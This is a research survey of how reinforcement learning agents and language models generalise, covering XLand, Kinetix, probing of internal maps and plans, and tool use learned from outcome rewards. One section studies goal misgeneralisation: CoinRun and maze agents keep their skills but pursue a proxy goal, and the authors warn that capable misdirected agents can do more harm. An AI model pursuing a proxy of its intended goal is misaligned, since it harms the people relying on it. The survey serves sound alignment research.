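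Training followed the pattern of the maze experiments by Duan and colleagues. The agent attempted each task, drawn from a pool of 25 billion, up to six times in a row. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent kept its memory between attempts. The team then fixed the agent's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and 30 that people had designed.

AdA did better with more attempts on more than 80% of the generated test tasks. In one hand-designed task, where combining the wrong pair of objects made them disappear, the agent first tried various combinations, some of which led to dead ends. After it found the solution, it carried it out more and more efficiently. Human players improved over a similar number of attempts on the hand-designed tasks, although lag in the game may have lowered their scores.

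Trying out combinations is an instrumental skill, and theory predicts that agents will learn to gather information under the conditions in this setting. The skill is also much broader than pulling an informative lever, because AdA had to work out what to test in each new world.

Transfer still depended on what training had included. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Its training had almost never included such situations. The ability to experiment was therefore not enough for AdA to improvise tools.

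### One reward rule, millions of tasks

In XLand, both the goal and the world change, so its agents have more goals and more variety than an agent trained on one game. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) separates these two factors by keeping the goal the same across tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. In each one, the agent must make the green shape touch the blue shape without touching the red one. It controls whatever motors and thrusters the puzzle contains, so it might have to drive a car, make a legged figure walk or work a gripper. It gets 1 point for success, loses 1 for touching red, and earns a little extra for bringing the green shape closer to the blue.

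After five billion training steps on generated puzzles, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed levels it had never seen, a smaller share of the medium ones, and few of the large ones. It could also steer unfamiliar machines towards a target, reliably with a car and less reliably with randomly assembled shapes.

In one level, a car has to jump a gap. It must first back away from the target to gather speed, which lowers its reward for being close to the target. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time before any training on the level, and a small amount of further training made it reliable. Both agents had the same reward rule, so the rule cannot explain the difference. The general agent had trained for longer overall, but more training might not have helped the single-level agent, which had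 no successes to learn from.

Matthews and colleagues stress that this was rare. Of the 74 hand-designed levels, only 2 were solved with earlier general training but not without it. The earlier training usually sped up learning on the large levels, but it slowed learning on at least one.

These agents may not count as narrowly trained. XLand's do not, because their reward, although a single number, covers an enormous family of goals. Kinetix is harder to classify. Its rule is as simple as "collect the coin", but following it in millions of different machines requires balance, timing and planning. Kinetix is broad if breadth is measured by how many different decisions affect the reward. Its results therefore show that an objective that sounds narrow can produce general skills, but not that narrow training does.

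Some recent work gives agents broader skills by scoring them on more goals. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with a new world in every episode, and defined 512 goals in it, from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. An ordinary agent learns only about the goal it is pursuing. Their agent updates its estimates for all 512 goals at every step, so if it passes a furnace while looking for wood, it also learns something about reaching furnaces. Learning about all the goals at once took only 34% longer than learning about one at a time.

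The method helps with the kind of incidental learning that Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents did poorly at. But it does so by scoring what would otherwise be learned incidentally, and a designer must list every goal and supply a test for it. The network did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than an ordinary agent on easy ones, because it learned all the goals at once and had to divide its capacity among them. Using it to teach a second network that was given the current goal from the start largely solved this problem.

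### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation and use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their CoinRun agents had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, and could still get past obstacles and monsters when the coin was elsewhere.

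The formal definition compares two explanations of a record of behaviour, $\tau$. In one, the behaviour comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and in the other it comes from a policy with no particular aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new situation is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the behaviour under the first explanation and $p_{\text{dev}}$ its probability under the second. The answer depends on which reward functions and policies the researcher considers plausible beforehand, so the definition is easier to apply in a small grid than in a complicated game.

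In CoinRun, a test on new levels is not enough to show that an agent has learned to seek the coin. The coin is at the far right of every level in the original game, including the test levels, so an agent that ignores it and runs right will pass a test like that of Cobbe and colleagues, however many levels the test includes. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 such levels. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent collected it in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage might come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

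Varying the feature that an agent might mistake for the goal helps the agent generalize. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that when the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent went on to find coins anywhere. The effect was weaker when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could lie. The agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

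Training sometimes leaves the intended goal ambiguous. In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, they chose the gem in 89% of the cases that counted. Neither choice is wrong under the training reward, because the training target was always both yellow and a line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when agents train on one goal and then another. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and the rest went on to train on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first.

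The agents chose so consistently that a single score for each object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of pairs that the researchers had not used to calculate the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. If the goals did share a feature, the agents became more attracted to it, and the second goal's new feature became less attractive than it otherwise would have.

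Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. If the level is 2, all features start at 0, and they are equally easy to learn, then training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond.

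| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

One agent was most recently trained to find diamonds but tends to choose a black cross over a black diamond, so its latest reward would be a poor guide to its behavior.

The full model, which lets some features be easier to learn than others, predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same type of network in the same type of maze.

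Langosco and colleagues point out that misgeneralised goals may be more dangerous than lost skills, since a capable agent can do more harm than an incompetent one. Varied training can increase this risk, because an agent trained on thousands of levels can navigate a new one well even when it is heading for the wrong place, whereas an agent that has memorised a few levels will probably struggle to navigate at all.

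### Variety, scale and memory

These comparisons suggest that general skills come mainly from varied training. Agents with the same objective generalised much better when they trained in more situations, and even an agent with superhuman performance at a single game could still have large gaps in its abilities. Larger networks and better memory also helped in experiments that changed one part of AdA's training at a time.

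| Change | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 25 billion training tasks instead of 200 million | Higher scores, especially with a larger network |
| Larger networks, from 6 million to 265 million parameters in the main component | Higher scores, especially after several attempts |
| Longer memory | Higher scores, especially after several attempts |
| Memory that can look up particular past moments, instead of a plain recurrent network | Much better adaptation |
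| Tasks matched to the agent's ability, instead of random ones | Much higher scores |

Memory helped more over several attempts than on the first, which fits the smaller experiments on exploration. The Kinetix agent didn't need memory because each puzzle was fully visible.

The benefits of larger networks and more varied tasks seem to depend on each other. The larger AdA network gained more from the larger pool of tasks, and the team suspects that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. The team also compared two pools of the same size and found that agents gained less from a larger network when they trained on the pool with simpler tasks.

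The Adaptive Agents Team ran each of these comparisons with only one random starting point, although results had varied little between starting points in an earlier check. The new tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, with the same physics, controls and kinds of object. The results are therefore strong evidence that variety broadens skills within XLand, but they don't show how an agent would do in a world with different physics.

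## What trained agents represent and plan internally

A test on new tasks measures only what an agent does, so it can miss knowledge that the agent has no need to use. Researchers can look for such knowledge by examining the agent's network while it runs. Theorems by Richens and colleagues show that an agent must have a world model if it does well on enough goals, and examining the network can also help show whether the agent plans with that model.

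### Reading a network, then changing it

The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer $k$ to a question, such as whether the agent has just hit a wall, it learns a list of weights $w_k$. It multiplies each activation, a number that the agent's network computes, by its weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The agent's own network stays fixed throughout.

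A successful probe proves little by itself, because the network may not have computed the information the probe finds, or may not use it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that a network can only make the information in its input easier to extract, not add to it. Every fact about a chess position follows from where the pieces stand, so a powerful enough probe could compute any chess concept from the board alone. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input, on an untrained network's activations or on random labels. Even a probe that passes these checks may have detected something that is only correlated with the concept.

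To test whether the network uses the information that a probe reads from its activations, researchers can add the probe's weights for answer $k$ to those activations, $g' = g + w_k$. This pushes the network towards the state that the probe associates with $k$. If the agent then acts as though $k$ were true, and adding random numbers of the same size doesn't have this effect, the network probably uses the information.

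### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The "blind" agents received their position and heading relative to the start, but no images and no signal when they hit a wall. At each step an agent could move 25 centimetres forward, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there, and received a small penalty for every step. The agents were not rewarded for mapping, and their general-purpose recurrent network had no component designed to hold a map.

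After about two billion training steps, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. They scored 62.9% on path efficiency, where the shortest route scores 100% and a failure scores zero. A hand-written program that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way scored 46%, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

With no memory of earlier steps, the agents almost never succeeded. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent covers 89 metres on average.

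To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from an agent that had reached its goal into a second blind agent, which then had to travel from the original starting point to the same goal. The second agent had trained with such memories, and its path efficiency was 85.0%. The fairest comparison is with second agents that received either an empty memory or one that an untrained network had formed on the same walk. These scored about 72%, so the trained memory added 13 points.

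The memory was just as useful for the return from the goal to the start. The second agent also skipped detours and sometimes crossed floor the first agent had never touched, though it usually stayed close to the earlier path. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the second was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point of that route on the way out and 55 on the way back.

A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% from an untrained network's memory. A linear probe was 98% accurate at detecting whether the agent had just hit a wall, and 96% accurate using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

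The collision sense and the map are instrumental, since an agent that cannot see has to work out where the walls are to reach its goal quickly. The return route is harder to classify. The first agent never had to go back, so knowing the route was of no direct use to it. But the way back depends on the same walls and distances as the way out, and the second agent needed training to use the memory. The return route is therefore better described as a by-product of the map than as separate knowledge.

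Other agents with much the same objective showed less sign of a map. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. For agents with a depth camera, floor plans from a trained agent's memory overlapped with the true ones slightly less than plans from an untrained network's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), although a second measure of accuracy favoured the trained agent. Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when the problem has no easier solution.

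### Plans without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Programs for such games often include a planner, a procedure that uses a model of the game to try out moves before making them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent with no planner or built-in model. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

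Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that planned would track, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". They trained probes to predict these future events from the 32 numbers for the square, and these probes did far better than probes given only the board.

Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes to drop a route that turned out to be blocked. Making the agent stand still for five steps before its first move made the decoded routes better predictions of what it later did.

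The researchers also tested whether the agent relied on these routes. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's own path, probe weights | Agent's own path, random numbers | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random numbers |
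|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random numbers varied enormously between the five sets tried, so almost any disturbance can sometimes divert the agent. Each set of 200 levels also had only 25 layouts, flipped and rotated. Even so, the probe weights worked far more reliably than the random numbers, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

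The paper defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. The evidence is strong that this agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it comes mostly from selected examples.

Planning is instrumental in Sokoban, since an agent that doesn't look ahead will get boxes stuck. During training, the decodable plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time to compute. The skill generalized somewhat within Sokoban, as the agent could form plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in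 a generic environment. The main agent's design helped, with a set of numbers for each square and several rounds of computation per move.

### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a separate search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. Unlike the Sokoban agent, AlphaZero had a built-in planner.

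McGrath and colleagues tested whether its network had nevertheless learned concepts that people use. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops. They then trained probes at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in training. For concepts with a numerical value $c$, they measured how close the probe's prediction $\hat{c}$ came:

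$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an $r^2$ of 1, and one that always guesses the average value $\bar{c}$ has an $r^2$ of 0. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, $r^2$ was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Many concepts became easier to decode at around 32,000 steps, when the program's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way.

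Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, so the network must look at least one move ahead without the search. The probes' errors in predicting Stockfish's assessment support this. Twelve of the largest were too favourable to White, and in all 12 positions White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounted for it.

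These concepts are almost certainly instrumental, because threats and king safety affect who wins. But McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the network's activations, so their evidence that it uses the concepts is indirect. They explain that it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly could push the network into a state that no real position produces.

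A few concepts were hard or impossible to decode, including how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. These failures are weak evidence that the network ignores what it doesn't need, because the probes could use only a small share of the activations. This limit may have made concepts about pawns especially hard to detect, since there are so many pawns on the board.

AlphaZero has also learned chess concepts that human players had not. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method for extracting these concepts from the network and checking that each is informative by teaching it to another AI system. It then tests with four of the world's top grandmasters whether people can understand and apply them. Though new to chess, the concepts are still about how to play it well.

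### Orbits without gravity

Almost any sound idea about chess could help a program win, so chess is a poor place to look for knowledge that training did not require. Planetary motion is a better place to look. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit without knowing what kept it there. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by gravity, which also explains much else. A model trained only to predict planets' positions needs something like Kepler's knowledge, but it doesn't need to know about gravity.

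Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ above 0.9999. To test whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it a little further on new tasks and observed how it generalised. If the model represented masses, relative positions and velocities, it should quickly learn tasks that depend on them.

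It did not. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

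The test is somewhat harsh, because the force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit barely does. The positions may therefore have contained little information about mass. But they did show the distance, and three of the five formulas didn't include it.

The failure may also depend on the type of network. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different network, designed with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered his law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the cause of the transformer's failure as an open question and investigates which built-in tendencies would lead a transformer to learn about forces.

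Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models to predict the next move from the earlier moves, and about 90% of the models' top predictions were legal. When they trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered as much of the board as it needed to find legal moves.

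### Latent learning in rats and machines

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether animals learn things before they have a use for them. They put rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well as the rats that had been fed from the beginning. A single rewarded trial could hardly have taught them the whole maze, so they must have learned much of it before they found any food. The rats that never found food improved only slightly over 17 days, according to another Macmillan textbook, so their performance alone would have shown little of what they knew.

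Psychologists call this latent learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* explains that how well it works in rats depends on what they do in the maze before the reward appears. Latent learning doesn't prove that rats have a complete map. In a later experiment, Tolman and colleagues blocked a roundabout route to food, and rats seemed to pick a new path that led straight there. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat that experiment, found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

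Lampinen and colleagues, whose maze agents did poorly at finding objects they had often passed, argue that the same weakness affects models trained on text. Suppose a model learns from the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". They expect the following results:

| Question | With the sentence in front of the model | From what it learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
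| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

Researchers trained a model from scratch on 20,000 made-up facts and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The model could reverse a new fact given in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the 200 reversals missing from its training data.

A second experiment used codes that replace each symbol with another. The model could recite a code's full definition and could apply the code when the definition was in view. Without the definition in view, it could not apply the parts of the code it had never practised using. Here the training did reward the model for learning the definition, but the knowledge did not carry over to a new use.

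Both problems largely disappeared when the researchers included the relevant training example in the model's input. This may explain why the blind agents' maps were so flexible. The agents held those maps in working memory during the episode, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' models had to rely on knowledge stored in their weights. However, the researchers selected the relevant examples themselves, and the model used them well only if its training had included facts and their reversals side by side. Without such training, it answered only about 12% of the missing reversals correctly.

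In one counterexample that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, a model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to answer as Latent's AI, it sometimes replied in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have associated the company with German, and they note that success rates in such studies are usually low. In their own experiments, models could often answer reversed questions when similar items shared similar properties, but did worse when the researchers weakened those associations.

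### How often unneeded knowledge appears

Nobody has measured how common such knowledge is. Researchers usually probe for properties they expect to matter, which favours finding instrumental knowledge. Simple probes can also miss information that a network stores in a complicated form.

The blind agents allow a more direct comparison, because a single path often contained both useful and useless stretches. In 216 episodes that Wijmans and colleagues examined by hand, 62% included at least one detour that looped back on itself, and the average detour lasted 101 steps. A decoder could generally reconstruct an agent's past positions from its memory, with an average error of about one metre for 100 steps earlier, but it made larger errors for positions on detours. The memory therefore kept less information about the parts of the path that did not help the agent reach the goal.

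In most tests for knowledge that training did not require, that knowledge was missing, incomplete or unusable. The exceptions were closely tied to something training did require, just as knowing the way back is closely tied to knowing the way out. On this evidence, networks seldom acquire substantial knowledge that is not useful for their training task, and when they do, they can seldom act on it.

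## Language models that learn to use tools when only answers are rewarded

Unlike most of the agents described so far, a language model begins reinforcement learning with many skills. For example, it can already write computer programs because its pretraining text contains many of them. Researchers have tested whether such a model will start running programs or searching for facts when training rewards only the right final answer.

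### How outcome-reward training works

The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer and writes several solutions, say 16, choosing its words partly at random so that the solutions differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

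In a common method called GRPO, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Search-R1*, the size of the change depends on how a solution did compared with the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO also rescales these weights by how much the rewards vary. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. PPO, which was used to train many of the game-playing agents, instead compares each reward with a second network's prediction.

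### Adding a code interpreter

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (Mai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ZeroTIR, a method that trains a model with access to a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the result. As it writes a solution, the model can start a block of Python code with the standard marker. When it finishes the block, the system pauses the model, runs the code on a separate server and adds the output to the text. The model then continues from there. Training adjusts the model only on the text it wrote, not on the interpreter's output.

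The reward has no term for running code, but training can still favour it. Let $c$ be the probability that the model uses code on a problem, $a_1$ its chance of a right answer when it does, and $a_0$ its chance when it doesn't. The expected reward is

$$c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0$$

and its slope with respect to $c$ is $a_1 - a_0$. Code use therefore grows only if it makes right answers more likely. A model whose first programs often fail may do better without them.

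### Code use without examples

Mai and colleagues started with base models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further. They trained the models on mathematics problems without examples of tool use and rewarded only correct answers. Code use fell at first and then rose, until the 7-billion-parameter model used code in 89% of its solutions. They attribute the early dip to the models' difficulty in writing working code, which fits the slope above. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size that did not receive this training never used the code interpreter they offered it.

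The trained model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 52.3%, compared with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a similar method without tools. Most of that gap comes from two of the sets, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition. The model with code solved 23 of their 60 problems, and SimpleRL-Zero solved 12. On the third set, which has 500 problems, the scores were 80.2% and 77.2%.

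A second comparison, over seven sets, is more informative because the models trained on the same problems with the same algorithm.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No code in training or in the test | 18.9% |
| No code in training, code available in the test | 22.7% |
| Code available in both | 31.0% |

The model in the middle row had access to the interpreter but rarely used it, so the gain came from training with the tool, not from access alone. The advantage was small for models with 32 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models make fewer of the mistakes that code prevents. Those trained with code averaged between 34.2% and 39.3%, depending on the settings, while one trained without it averaged 35.9%.

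The models usually learned to use code in a simple way. Some could run code up to 20 times per problem, but over 90% of the correct solutions that used code ran it only once. Mai and colleagues suggest that early attempts at several runs earned little reward because the code was poor, so the models settled on writing a single good program. Running code several times still helped on hard problems. When a test allowed 16 runs, models trained with up to 8 beat those trained with up to 2 by more than ten points on the AIME problems.

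*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained a model in much the same way, and it also learned when to run code and when to reason in words. It scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, 14 points more than a model trained without tools. However, the starting model already specialised in mathematics, and Mai and colleagues argue that existing skill with tools makes it harder to see what the reward contributes.

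Even in ZeroTIR, the researchers supplied the interface, and pretraining supplied the knowledge of Python. The model could already mark a block of code, much as the hide-and-seek agents already had actions for grabbing and locking. It learned from the reward to write code for these problems and rely on the result. Code was a means to correct answers, but that doesn't settle whether the training created a new ability or drew out an existing one.

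### Starting from worked examples

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) explicitly taught a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools before any reinforcement learning. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded any solution whose final answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the remaining solutions. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

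The original model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME problems. The worked examples alone raised this to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. A version that reasoned only in words reached 40.0%, although it trained for more than twice as many steps. By the end of training, about 98% of solutions contained code. The programs were nearly five times as long as before reinforcement learning and appeared earlier in the solution.

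ReTool is poor evidence that reward alone produces tool use, because imitation had already taught the model to use code. It is better evidence that reward can refine a skill. For example, the model learned to repair its own programs. When one program called a function that it didn't define, the interpreter returned an error, and the model wrote a corrected version. Feng and colleagues call this an emergent ability, since no training examples were designed to teach it. But in their sample of the model's reasoning from before reinforcement learning, the model already stops to redo faulty arithmetic, and correcting code after an explicit error message is a fairly small step from that.

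*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate approach in which developers put worked examples in the prompt and gradually remove them during training.

### Searching for facts

A search engine gives a model access to facts it may not have learned, so using one is a clearer case of gathering information. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen models to answer factual questions with a search engine that covers Wikipedia. The prompt allowed any number of searches, and the reward depended only on whether the answer exactly matched the correct one.

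For the first hundred training steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model mostly learned to drop unnecessary words. After that, it searched more and more often, and its reward rose substantially. Jin and colleagues trained on two collections of questions and tested on seven. The table shows their average results for this model and two alternatives.

| Method | The two training collections | The five new collections |
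|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with search | 45.7% | 42.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| No training, passages retrieved automatically | 32.4% | 29.6% |

The advantage over automatic retrieval was almost as large on the new collections as on the familiar ones, so the model had not just learned which searches suited its training questions. However, it used the same search engine and copy of Wikipedia for all seven collections. The advantage also varied with the starting model and the algorithm, ranging from about 5 to 13 points for 7-billion-parameter models and from about 3 to 7 points for 3-billion-parameter models.

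Theory predicts this skill because the answer often depends on facts the model doesn't have, and those facts differ from question to question. The search engine also has to be good enough to help. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that the engine's quality strongly influences training, with better engines making learning more stable. Searching carried no penalty in Jin and colleagues' experiments, unlike listening for the tiger, so the model had little reason to learn when a search was unnecessary.

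### Coding agents that explore more, or less

Longer tasks leave more room for exploration. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that trains models to do tasks through a computer's command line. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on records of another model fixing software bugs. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on short programming problems, each requiring a single Python function, and rewarded it only when the function passed all its tests.

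On 100 held-out tasks in repairing real software projects, the model's success rate rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. It solved 18 tasks that it had previously failed, and failed only one that it had previously solved. It averaged 41 tool calls per attempt, up from 31, and used nearly twice as many phrases in which it corrected itself. None of the reinforcement learning problems had required it to find its way around a project.

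Raoof and colleagues describe the change as more exploration. But their counts don't show how much of the activity was exploration, because nearly all the tool calls were terminal commands, which can inspect a file, change it or run a test. They also report a 116% increase in the text the agent wrote while thinking, but this was from 30 tokens (word fragments) to 65, out of several thousand per attempt. The agent was more persistent, and some of the extra work was probably investigation.

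They suggest that the rewards in this dataset encouraged effort. The agent solved about half the problems and found it hard to improve, so working longer was the main way to earn more. Later in training, its reasoning grew so long that around 80% of its attempts ran out of time, and its average reward fell from about 0.5 to below 0.15. The tested version came from before this collapse.

The same training process had the opposite effect with a second dataset, made of tasks like those given to freelancers. The agent made 8% fewer tool calls and corrected itself 59% less often. This suggests that outcome rewards have no general tendency to produce exploration. The two results are not entirely comparable, because Raoof and colleagues seem to have measured the second agent on financial research tasks instead of software repairs.

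The initial bug-fixing records were essential. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, its success rate on the repair tasks fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. ZeroTIR could start without examples because a single short program often solved a problem. Long tasks offer few such early successes, as in DoorKey.

### Tool choice based on superficial cues

A model that often uses a tool may still have learned the wrong rule for when to use it. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web or run Python. The model trained on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code. Each experiment added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a made-up web index label or the word "reference" in brackets.

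"Search when the question is factual" and "search when the cue is there" fit this training equally well, just as "go to the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. To distinguish them, Yang and colleagues gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched:

$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem without cue})$$

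The model searched on 40.1% of simple arithmetic problems with the web index label and 0.9% of the same problems without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. Before training, the label made almost no difference.

The needless searches often did little harm. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems was 83.0% with the web index label and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would have missed most of the change in behavior. Outcome rewards don't correct the habit because, when a search makes no difference to the answer, $a_1 - a_0$ is zero and training doesn't make searching less likely. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, did more harm, reducing accuracy on the same problems from 93.4% to 81.6%.

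Yang and colleagues then weakened the link for this instruction by adding it to some mathematics problems during training. The table shows how much more often the trained model searched with the instruction than without it.

| Share of training questions with the cue that were factual | Extra searches, harder mathematics | Extra searches, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
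| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect was clear at 80% and above and largely absent at 70% and below. The exact threshold is uncertain because each row comes from a single 30-step training run with one cue. Still, the shortcut persisted even with 20% counterexamples, whereas moving the coin in 2% of levels had helped the CoinRun agents considerably.

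Adding cues that suggested code to the mathematics problems did not have a comparable effect on Python use. Yang and colleagues link this to competence. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely changed on mathematics, so cues could trigger a successful search habit but no such habit with Python. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues added to factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. Competence is a plausible explanation, but the factual task was always the one the model had learned well, so other differences between the two tasks or tools could be responsible.

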